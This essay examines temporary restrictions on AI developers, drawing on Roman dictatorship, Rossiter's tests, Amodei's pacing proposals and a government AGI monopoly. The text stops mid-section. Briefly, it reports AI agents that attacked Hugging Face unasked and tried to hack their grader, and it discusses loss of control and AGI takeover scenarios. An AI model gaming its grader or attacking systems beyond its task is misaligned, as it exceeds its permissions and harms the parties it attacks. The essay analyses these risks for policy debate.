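# Temporary restrictions on AI developers: how they are justified and whether they end

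## What counts as a temporary regime, and how one can end

A temporary restrictive regime is a set of unusually tight controls that its makers say will end on a set date, when a condition is met, or by a later decision. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed such regimes for the developers of advanced AI, usually arguing that safety methods or public institutions need time to catch up with the technology. Some of the proposals would suspend ordinary democratic procedure for a while or put a great deal of power into few hands. Their supporters accept this partly because they expect it to be short, so it matters a lot whether such regimes end.

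In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives neither an end date nor a condition for lifting the order. The Commerce Department lifted it eighteen days later, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). On that evidence, the order had most features of a temporary regime, but nobody had promised that it would be brief. A government that stops a company from offering a model and says the restriction is temporary has a harder problem, because an official must at some point judge that the danger is small enough to lift it.

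### Whom it binds, who decides, what ends it

Most proposals bind developers, for instance by barring a company from training or releasing a certain model, or by allowing it to offer the model only to approved customers. A regime can also bind the AI systems themselves, for instance by requiring a system to act only with human approval until its overseers have good evidence that it is safe to give it more autonomy. A company that wants a restriction lifted can lobby, go to court or complain in public. Anthropic, for example, disputed the June order on the day it arrived. An AI system has no legal standing to do any of this, so a restriction on it ends only if a person takes up the matter.

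The decision to restrict can come from a legislature, an executive, an appointed body, a coalition of states or the company itself. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), a database entry, classes the June order as an export ban by the executive branch. Before that order, Anthropic had already restricted itself by releasing Mythos only to a group of key partners. Government and company decisions can also overlap. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI replied that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to Gold. When the government makes a request instead of issuing an order, the company may have nothing to appeal and outsiders may have no text to read.

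What ends a regime matters mostly through the default, meaning what happens if nobody does anything. Under a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it, inaction ends the restriction. Where the end depends on a later decision, inaction keeps the restriction going indefinitely. An exit criterion, a stated condition that must hold before the restriction lifts, looks automatic and mostly isn't: someone has to find that the condition holds, and until they do the restriction stays. (A moratorium, a ban that its makers declare to be temporary, can have any of these endings.)

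A decision is "non-democratic" here if it is made without ordinary legislation, elections or open review. An elected government can lawfully make such decisions. Anthropic complained that the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a "statutory process" that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Anthropic was losing business, so its view of the merits deserves less weight, but the procedural safeguards it found missing are roughly those that non-democratic decisions lack.

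The American legal scholars Levinson and Balkin describe a stronger version of the idea in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, where a constitutional dictator is a person or institution with the right to make binding rules and apply them to particular cases "unhindered by timely legal checks". In the United States, they argue, presidents gain this power without claiming to be above the law, because Congress keeps granting discretion that is almost unreviewable in practice. Much of it goes to specialised agencies, which they call "distributed dictatorships". Their examples are the Federal Reserve's response to the financial crisis and the quarantine powers of the Centers for Disease Control. An agency that could halt the training of an AI model would fit the description if no court could intervene quickly.

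### Six outcomes

People who say that a regime "ended" can mean quite different things.

- Lapse: the power runs out or its holder gives it up, and nothing takes its place. Nearly all Roman dictators resigned once they had done their task.
- Repeated renewal: the regime stays temporary on paper while somebody keeps extending it. In 43 BC Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus received the power to make laws without the Senate for five years, and they took five more when the term had run out.
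- Conversion: the temporary power becomes part of ordinary, permanent law. Julius Caesar became dictator in 46 BC for one year and ended up holding the office for life.
- Replacement by a milder regime: before lifting the June order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos to selected organisations.
- Formal end with a residue, meaning duties, agencies or habits that remain afterwards. The June order ended with Anthropic committed to work with the authorities on security protocols for future models, and with the Commerce Department reserving the right to reimpose licences, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, a news report.
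- Withdrawal before the danger has passed: a Roman dictator could be forced out with his task undone if there turned out to be a fault in the auspices, the religious signs under which a consul had named him.

One regime can pass through several of these outcomes. In under three weeks, the June order went from a full stop to a milder regime to a formal end with a residue, and whether it "ended" depends on which of those an observer has in mind. The same problem affects any statistic about emergency powers, the authorities that let an executive act outside ordinary procedure because of an urgent threat. A count of how many ended is of little use unless the person counting explains how they classified conversions and residues. A regime withdrawn before the danger has passed does end as promised, but it fails to serve its purpose.

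### The Roman dictatorship

Writers on temporary power nearly always start with Rome. When the city faced a threat, or needed something done that its two annually elected consuls could not do, one of the consuls named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked every other magistrate within his task. He resigned when he had finished it and, by the usual account, could serve no more than six months. Fulcrum's *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, a publisher's page for Mark Wilson's 2021 history of the office, puts the number of dictatorships at 85 or more over three centuries, for purposes ranging from repelling invaders to appeasing the gods.

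The record looks very good. *Dictator* (2022), a review of Wilson's book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, gives 66 cases, and in only one did a dictator try to stay in office beyond his mandate. (The gap between 66 and 85 presumably comes from thin evidence about some of the dictators.) Mandates did expand in other ways. Some dictators received an extra military task, and others held elections or passed laws unrelated to the reason for their appointment, but they left office afterwards.

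The six-month limit probably did little to make Roman dictators give up power. The historians Livy and Dionysius mention it for the earliest dictators, but some dictators stayed longer, and Wilson thinks the limit fell out of use once the first holders had set the example of resigning as soon as the job was done. Rome relied instead on an exit criterion, and the dictator himself judged whether he had met it. Wilson attributes the dictators' good behaviour to their isolation. A dictator stood alone before the whole community and, until the first century BC, could not count on an army loyal to him personally (the reviewer thinks this last point debatable). The consuls stayed in office during a dictatorship, and the Senate controlled the money.

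These numbers call for some caution because the surviving accounts are mainly literary and date from centuries after the early dictators, and the general descriptions of the office often contradict the detailed stories. Cicero's description is closer to a prescription for an ideal republic than to a report. The count of one overstayer in 66 partly reflects how Romans liked to remember their dictators.

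The Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years after 202 BC. Then Sulla, who had just won a civil war, obtained the office in 82 BC by a special law and for an indefinite period. Caesar later held it too. The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in *Dictatorship* (1926) that these two had nothing in common with the earlier dictators except the title. Wilson is less critical of Sulla, who resigned when he thought his task was complete, although no fixed term required him to. Caesar's last dictatorships were "in perpetuo", which Wilson reads as "uninterrupted", meaning that Caesar would keep the power for as long as he saw fit and might have given it up one day. Caesar was assassinated while still dictator, and Antony then banned the office. The ban had limited effect. Augustus could turn down the dictatorship in 22 BC because he had found other routes to absolute rule.

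Caesar differed from the early dictators because he had an army and needed nobody's cooperation. Elmer Hilpert, a law professor, made a related point in his review of *Constitutional Dictatorship*, the 1948 book by the political scientist Clinton Rossiter. He wrote that the only controls on a Roman dictator were public opinion and the dictator's own political morality. If that is right, the short term and the defined task are the less important parts of the Roman model for a modern regime to copy.

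### Restoring an order or founding a new one

Later theorists looked for a stronger safeguard than good character. The Philippine Supreme Court surveyed them in *G.R. No. 171396* (2006), a ruling on President Arroyo's declaration of a national emergency. John Locke allowed the Crown to act against the law when the nation was in danger, but conceded that the people's only recourse against abuse was to "appeal to Heaven". Rousseau relied on a fixed term for emergency powers. Machiavelli wanted the constitution to set out the emergency procedure in advance, because he worried that once people got used to breaking the law for good purposes, someone would break it for bad ones under the same pretext.

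Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, defined dictatorship by its purpose. In his account, a dictatorship sets aside legal limits to overcome an abnormal situation, so it presupposes a normal one as its goal. A commissarial dictator is appointed under the existing constitution, stays within its framework and works to restore the order that the crisis disturbed. A sovereign dictator acts after the old legal order has gone and works to create a new one. Both can call themselves provisional. The French National Assembly of 1848 and the Weimar National Assembly of 1919 were sovereign dictatorships in Schmitt's sense, and the Weimar dictatorship lasted until there was a constitution. But a revolutionary party may also rule "provisionally" until the people can freely express their will, in which case the party itself decides when they can.

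The distinction matters for AI proposals even though none of them would abolish a whole legal order. If one model is banned until its maker fixes a known flaw, there is a clear normal state to return to. A regime meant to last until institutions have caught up depends on institutions that do not exist yet, and whoever runs it will probably have a large say in deciding when they do. Such a regime can be commissarial in its legal form but, like a sovereign dictatorship, end only when something new has been put in place.

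Commissarial form did not guarantee much in Germany, Schmitt's own country. Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution let the president suspend basic rights temporarily, though parliament could have the measures revoked. The article also called for a further law to set the details and limits, which parliament had still not passed by June 1926. In 1923, a military commander acting under the article forbade Saxony's state parliament to meet. Hilpert blamed the later failure of Article 48 less on missing rules than on a crisis that never really stopped.

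### Rossiter's tests

Rossiter defined constitutional dictatorship as the delegation of extraordinary powers to the executive to meet a crisis, followed by their return once the crisis is over. He thought that democracies needed the device, and after surveying Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States he set eleven conditions for it. As the court lists them in *G.R. No. 171396*, they come to this:

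1. The regime is necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
2. The people who will hold the power do not make the decision to begin.
3. The government provides specifically for the end before it starts.
4. Every use of the power follows constitutional or legal requirements.
5. No change to rights or procedures goes further than the crisis demands.
6. No measure is permanent in character or effect.
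7. The people who run the regime represent every part of the citizenry with an interest in defending the constitution.
8. Somebody remains ultimately responsible for each action.
9. The people who hold the power do not make the decision to end it.
10. The regime does not outlast the crisis.
11. Afterwards government returns as completely as possible to its earlier condition.

Much of this depends on the second and ninth conditions. The rule that a regime must not outlast the crisis is empty if the person holding power also decides whether the crisis is over. He has reasons to say it isn't, since the power is useful to him and he will be blamed if he gives it up and something goes wrong, and he often controls the information about the crisis. Two other theorists of the period, Frederick Watkins and Carl Friedrich, also insisted that a dictator must not determine whether an emergency exists.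 Rossiter explicitly applied the rule to the end of an emergency as well as its beginning.

By this measure, Rome did only half of what Rossiter wanted. Someone other than the dictator declared the emergency, a separation Levinson and Balkin praise, but the dictator himself decided when to resign. The June 2026 order met neither condition, since the executive branch both imposed and lifted it. A company that restricts itself also decides when the restriction starts and ends, but because it bears the burden, it has a reason to end the restriction too soon rather than prolong it.

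American practice as a whole departs from the tests. Lebovitz (2025), in *Dictatorship in the American Founding*, finds that the national and state governments experimented widely with emergency rule on the Roman model during the Revolutionary War. The framers then left it out of the Constitution, mainly because they thought it unsuited to modern government and less because they feared concentrated power. No separate body was given the job of declaring emergencies. Levinson (2020), in *"Constitutional Dictatorship" and the Iron Cage of the U.S. Constitution*, recounts that Rossiter already considered the American form deficient, partly because presidents can declare emergencies with little restraint. The powers that Congress then grants usually remain available to later presidents, sometimes for use in very different situations. Dean (2002), a former White House counsel, writes in his column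 *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency* that Rossiter's most chilling finding was that each national crisis had left the country a little less democratic.

Scott and Cotter, whose criticism the Philippine court also reports, did not accept the framework. They held that talk of constitutional dictatorship distorts the problem because the phrase implies that constitutional processes stop. They preferred to ask whether adequate procedures exist for keeping a government responsible while it uses whatever powers it needs. They and Rossiter disagree about whether democracy should ever be suspended, but in practice both positions require somebody outside the executive who can call a halt.

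The Philippine ruling shows how hard that is to arrange. The court held that the president could declare a national emergency alone. Without a statute, however, she could neither take over private businesses nor decide when the circumstances that might justify a takeover had ceased. The second limit is close to Rossiter's ninth condition. But to decide whether the threat justified calling out the armed forces, the judges asked only whether she had acted arbitrarily. They put the burden of proof on the challengers and declined to investigate beyond the parties' filings. The government supplied a detailed account of the danger, the challengers had nothing to rebut it with, and the court accepted it. An outside body deciding when an AI restriction ends would be in much the same position unless it could examine the models itself.

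## The case for restricting developers until safety catches up

The usual argument for temporarily restricting AI developers has four premises: advanced AI could do irreversible harm, developers are making it more capable faster than anyone is learning to make it safe, competition stops any one company from slowing down alone, and people would use a delay to learn how to reduce the danger. All four are needed to conclude that a government should restrict all developers until safety work catches up. If the harm were reversible, for example, society could learn from its mistakes, as it did with cars and aeroplanes. If nobody learned anything during a delay, it would only postpone the disaster.

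Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has become the argument's most prominent advocate. He called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His rules would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would protect established firms from newcomers who can't afford to comply. That is a good reason to check his premises against other people's evidence, though some people outside Anthropic hold stronger versions of them.

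### The premises and who holds them

Irreversibility changes the value of waiting. Suppose a developer believes that releasing a new model has a 96% chance of bringing a benefit of 50 and a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe with a harm of 1,000 (these numbers are made up). Releasing it now has an expected value of 8, so going ahead looks reasonable. Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the value by 5, but the developer learns for certain which outcome would occur. The developer can then release the model only if it is safe, which raises the expected value to 43. If the developer learns nothing during the year, the expected value of waiting is only 3, so releasing the model immediately is better.

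Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open. Most of that gain disappears if people can easily undo the harm from releasing a model, because they could then release it, see what happens and repair the damage. The gain also shrinks if the wait is hard to undo, since a developer who can still release the model after a year's delay loses that choice if the ban is never lifted. The argument from irreversibility therefore counts against permanent restrictions as well as reckless releases.

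Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, prominent AI researchers, have warned that AI able to replicate and improve itself could threaten humanity's existence, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Amodei's main example is less extreme. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Companies and governments could probably repair such damage, at great expense. Scenarios in which people permanently lose control of AI are extrapolations to systems that do not exist yet.

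There is better evidence that capability is advancing quickly. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer that perhaps a few dozen top human researchers now drive the biggest innovations in the field. A company with AI of the same quality could run thousands or millions of copies, which would leave less time to deal with every other risk. Interviews with AI researchers suggest that progress could speed up by a factor of between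 two and twenty, while Davidson considers a thousandfold leap in capability within a year possible. These estimates vary too widely to be much use as a forecast. No comparable measure exists of how fast safety work advances, so the claim that it is falling behind is partly a judgement.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from AI Snake Oil, rejects the premise. It argues that AI resembles electricity or the internet, that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, and that drastic interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks) would therefore make things much worse. The essay predates the acceleration that Amodei describes, but much of its argument is about how slowly people adopt a technology, which faster progress in the laboratories does not settle.

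Amodei accepts a moderate form of the competition premise. He thinks the most effective way to slow down is a rule for every US company that builds frontier models, those at or near the highest current level of capability, because a rule also binds companies that would refuse to cooperate. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, summarizes his view as being that a single company backing out of its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. Still, a company can slow down a little on its own, perhaps by weeks but hardly by years. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

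An agreement among the companies would solve that problem, but competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote a guide to this risk, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, within two months of Amodei's first essay. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. This legal obstacle is the main reason an argument about safety research becomes an argument for state power.

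Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). He would also use the time to work out what happens inside models, known as interpretability, to test them better and to run the companies more carefully, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He thinks extra time has only recently become this valuable.

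### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. No leading laboratory stopped, and no government imposed one.

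Amodei still thinks the proposed six-month pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that legislators who set detailed rules too early would probably have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. In a policy framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) still described evaluating and governing frontier AI as a young discipline.

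Amodei's view changed considerably within a year. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and that its institutions might lack the maturity to use it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei then ruled out doing very much about it because others would go ahead regardless. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China.

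Passing laws takes time, so Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted companies to start voluntarily. By 30 November he was asking Congress for binding rules. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, thought Amodei's plan was too weak, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

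The 2023 letter called for a pause with a stated minimum length. Under the pacing proposals, the length of the slowdown would depend mostly on progress in safety work, so someone would have to judge when that progress was sufficient.

### Amodei's five principles

Under Amodei's proposal a company would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and not only before selling it. It would have to disclose serious incidents to the public, but could show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators alone. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it found the risk unacceptable, through a defined administrative process. And evaluators with roughly an employee's access would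 work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks. (HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary very hostile to him, outlines all this in some detail.)

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these three principles but doubts they would have much force. He does not see how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He also says that the companies now hosting evaluators have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

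Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He calls the full version, in which AI designs and trains the next model without human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised". He says today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. He wants the law to require a company that has trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for work on safety, security and alignment. The wait would give people time to study the new model before it helps design the next one. In a passage quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running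 away.

Even a short wait could limit how quickly AI models build their successors. Suppose each new model halves the time needed to build the next, starting from six months. The generations then take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them fit within a single year. (In practice, a shortage of computing power or something else would slow this down.) If the company must wait 90 days before each new model can start work on its successor, it can produce only about four generations a year, however fast its AI works. A 60-day wait allows six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself allows 26.

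The wait limits how often capability can jump but not how far, and older models can go on doing research during it. A company could also try to advance in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable". For any one model, the wait ends after a set number of days, even if nobody has learned anything. The requirement itself would be permanent unless Congress changed the law or included an expiry date, so each new frontier model would start a new wait.

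The fifth principle ties the pace of development to safety. An agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements. It could block the training or use of a model that crossed a threshold without meeting them, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and he suggests giving the job to the AI body at NIST, the US standards agency. The restriction would end when the company met the requirements, but the agency that wrote them would also decide whether the company had met them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could block it. Amodei's administrative process partly answers this objection, but Rossiter would have wanted someone other than the agency to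 decide when the restriction ends.

### Why he rejects a full pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed this.

Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He wants to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country. If Amodei would still refuse, his argument depends on his other two reasons, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely or would notice in time if it couldn't. That complaint seems fair. The promise to stop is also a kind of exit criterion, but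 the company itself judges whether it has been met.

Eli Lifland, of the research group AI Futures Project, draws the opposite conclusion from the same premises. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, not the one or two that Amodei speaks of, so if he is right, a 90-day wait would achieve very little.

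### How much risk of permanence the argument can bear

All these people want a restriction that lifts one day. How sure they need to be of that depends on what they think the restriction achieves, and a simple inequality, offered here purely as an illustration, shows the connection. A restriction is worthwhile if

aL > d + qP

where a is the cut in the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss from a catastrophe, d is the cost of the delay, q is the chance that the restriction never ends, and P is the loss if it never does. Solving for q gives the break-even chance of permanence, (aL − d)/P. This is the highest chance of the restriction never ending at which imposing it still makes sense.

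Take a cut of two percentage points (a = 0.02), a catastrophe that costs 1,000, a delay that costs 5, and a permanent restriction that costs 100. The restriction brings an expected benefit of 20 and costs 5 in delay, which leaves 15 to set against the risk of permanence. It is worthwhile as long as q is below 0.15. With L and d unchanged, the break-even chance varies like this:

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | P = 50 | P = 100 | P = 500 | P = 1,000 |
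| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 point | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 points | 30% | 15% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 5 points | 90% | 45% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 10 points | any | 95% | 19% | 9.5% |

The break-even chance is the risk of permanence at which a restriction's expected benefits equal its expected losses. Doubling P, the loss from a permanent restriction, halves the break-even chance. Halving a, the restriction's reduction in the chance of catastrophe, lowers it by more, because the loss from the delay stays the same. If a falls from two percentage points to one, the break-even chance falls from 15% to 5%. Nobody can estimate that reduction to within one percentage point, so two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether a 10% risk of permanence is tolerable, and no available evidence would settle it.

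The loss from a permanent ban on new frontier models might be 100 or far more. The loss from a permanent 90-day wait would be much smaller, since companies would keep building and selling models. If d were 1 and P were 5, a wait that cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points would be worthwhile even if it were certain to last forever. People who want a full stop therefore have much more reason to worry about whether it ends than people who support Amodei's speed limit.

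The inequality treats a and q as independent, but they probably aren't. If a regime is hard to lift, companies will struggle to escape it while the danger lasts, which raises a, but officials may never get round to ending it.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated, in this case ordinary human mortality. He counts only what happens to people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and assumes that superintelligence could greatly lengthen and improve their lives. His models allow for safety research progressing over time, people valuing the near future more than the distant one, quality of life differing before and after superintelligence, and each extra year of life counting for somewhat less than the one before.

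Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A rough calculation (not his own) shows why. If people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 400 if they survived its arrival, building it gives them more expected years as long as the chance that it kills them is below 90%. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date for building it even earlier, presumably because many of them are old or ill and can't wait.

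His results still allow for a delay. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, those who die during a year's delay lose an 80% chance of a much longer life. By this rough estimate, another year of waiting is worthwhile if safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.64 percentage points in that year. A total cut of two points would justify a delay of roughly three years.

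For many settings of his models, Bostrom's best strategy is to move quickly until the technology is available, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The strategy fits Amodei's remark about bacteria, since researchers learn most from a system close to the one that worries them, but it doesn't fit well with Lifland's immediate pause. It also requires developers to stop when the system is most valuable and they are most tempted to use it.

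Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. On his assumptions, a pause that became permanent would be about the worst case, because everyone now alive would die of the condition that the surgery might have cured. In the inequality, P would then be close to L. With P at 1,000, the two-point cut would justify accepting at most a 1.5% chance of permanence, down from 15%.

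For someone who also counts future generations, P is probably a much smaller fraction of L, because extinction would deprive all of them of their lives, while a permanent ban would leave them alive but poorer and sicker than they could have been. Bostrom leaves this perspective out, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says that finding the best date all things considered would require including other factors. He also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. An earlier essay, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, takes the standpoint of humanity as a whole. It expresses surprise at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and notes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. The people who run AI companies are mortal too, so they may accept more risk than humanity should.

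### Rivals abroad

Many opponents of a slowdown accept that AI is dangerous but say that China will keep developing it. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. According to HotAir, Chinese companies released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and one came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. If a less careful rival takes the lead, the restriction could raise the chance of catastrophe, in which case *a* in the inequality would be negative.

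The most careful reply is that Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They train their models on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even widen.

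This reply works better for some restrictions than for others. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would limit how a company uses a new model in its own research. The company could still sell the model, and Chinese companies could still learn from it. The wait therefore belongs with the restrictions on inputs and methods that ChinaTalk treats separately, which would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Amodei would try to protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres and making models harder to steal or copy.

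Even so, the "extra year or two" that he hopes for is longer than a lead of six or seven months. ChinaTalk thinks the lead could be 13 or 14 months without copying, which would be just enough for one extra year but not two. The many years that Lifland has in mind would far exceed any such lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. The objection is therefore weak against a delay of a few months but strong against a long one that only the United States observes.

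### Whether a delay would teach anything

Amodei's own view of a pause in 2023 is the best evidence that time alone is not enough. If he is right, a six-month pause then would have delayed development by six months and taught researchers almost nothing about the systems that matter. Someone could object to a pause today in the same way, arguing that the models of 2026 will seem primitive beside their successors. Amodei replies that current models already act on their own, and sometimes cheat or attack things they were never told to attack, so researchers can study the dangerous behaviour directly. The Hugging Face incident supports him by showing that the behaviour exists, but it is not yet evidence that anyone can learn to remove it within a year or two.

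Anthropic says delaying its next training run helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. So a delay can produce useful work. But patching software is a familiar task that enough people can finish, while nobody knows how many researchers or months it would take to align a superintelligence.

A delay could also stop some kinds of learning. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thought that research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety practices early and improve them as problems showed up, as they do with their products. On that view, much of the knowledge comes from building and using models, so a complete stop would prevent some of that learning. A slowdown of the kind Amodei wants would allow most of it to continue,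 which may be the best argument for slowing development rather than pausing it.

If Karnofsky's estimate of decades is closer than Amodei's estimate of a year or two, many of the people a restriction was meant to protect would die before safety caught up. For them, the restriction would differ little from a permanent ban.

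## The case for a temporary government monopoly on advanced AI

Amodei's rules would leave several companies building frontier models within a few months of one another. A government, or a few governments together, could instead concentrate the most advanced AI in a single project, ban competitors and promise to share control later. With no rival close behind, the project could slow down whenever it had to. But it would also hold far more power than any regulator, which would make its promise to share control harder to enforce.

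The philosopher William MacAskill has worked out a detailed version of this case, partly with Rose Hadshar, a colleague at Forethought. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can, and more cheaply. His conclusions are tentative. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of the work as unfinished research that nobody there plans to continue. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI will improve itself less explosively and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

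### From the first AGI to a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar begin by noting that any developer of AGI must decide which instructions and values the AI will follow. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including on later changes. If alignment works, the board then controls the AGI and whatever the AGI builds. If the AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. It might automate 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative but think it plausible enough to plan for. A project with this advantage could still hand power back, for example by publishing its models,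 "but that would be the project's choice".

A private company is least likely to get that far, because its own government could see what was happening and take it over. No higher authority could take over a government project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components until it shared its models. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest for outsiders to restrain. MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless recommend a coalition, because they think it is least likely to become a dictatorship.

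They support this with a simple model. If the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, the risk is 20% when one leader controls the project and 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, when four leaders would all have to agree. The calculation assumes that the leaders decide independently. If there were a 3% chance of a war scare that pushed all of them toward autocracy, the risk could not fall below 3% however many countries joined. The calculation also assumes that all four leaders are needed. If one country could seize the computers by itself, adding the other three would not reduce the risk.

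These differences are large enough to determine whether the monopoly is justified. In the earlier example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. If a permanent autocracy would be as bad as that catastrophe, the highest acceptable chance of the monopoly becoming permanent would be 1.5%. A risk of 0.16% is well below that limit, but 3% is above it.

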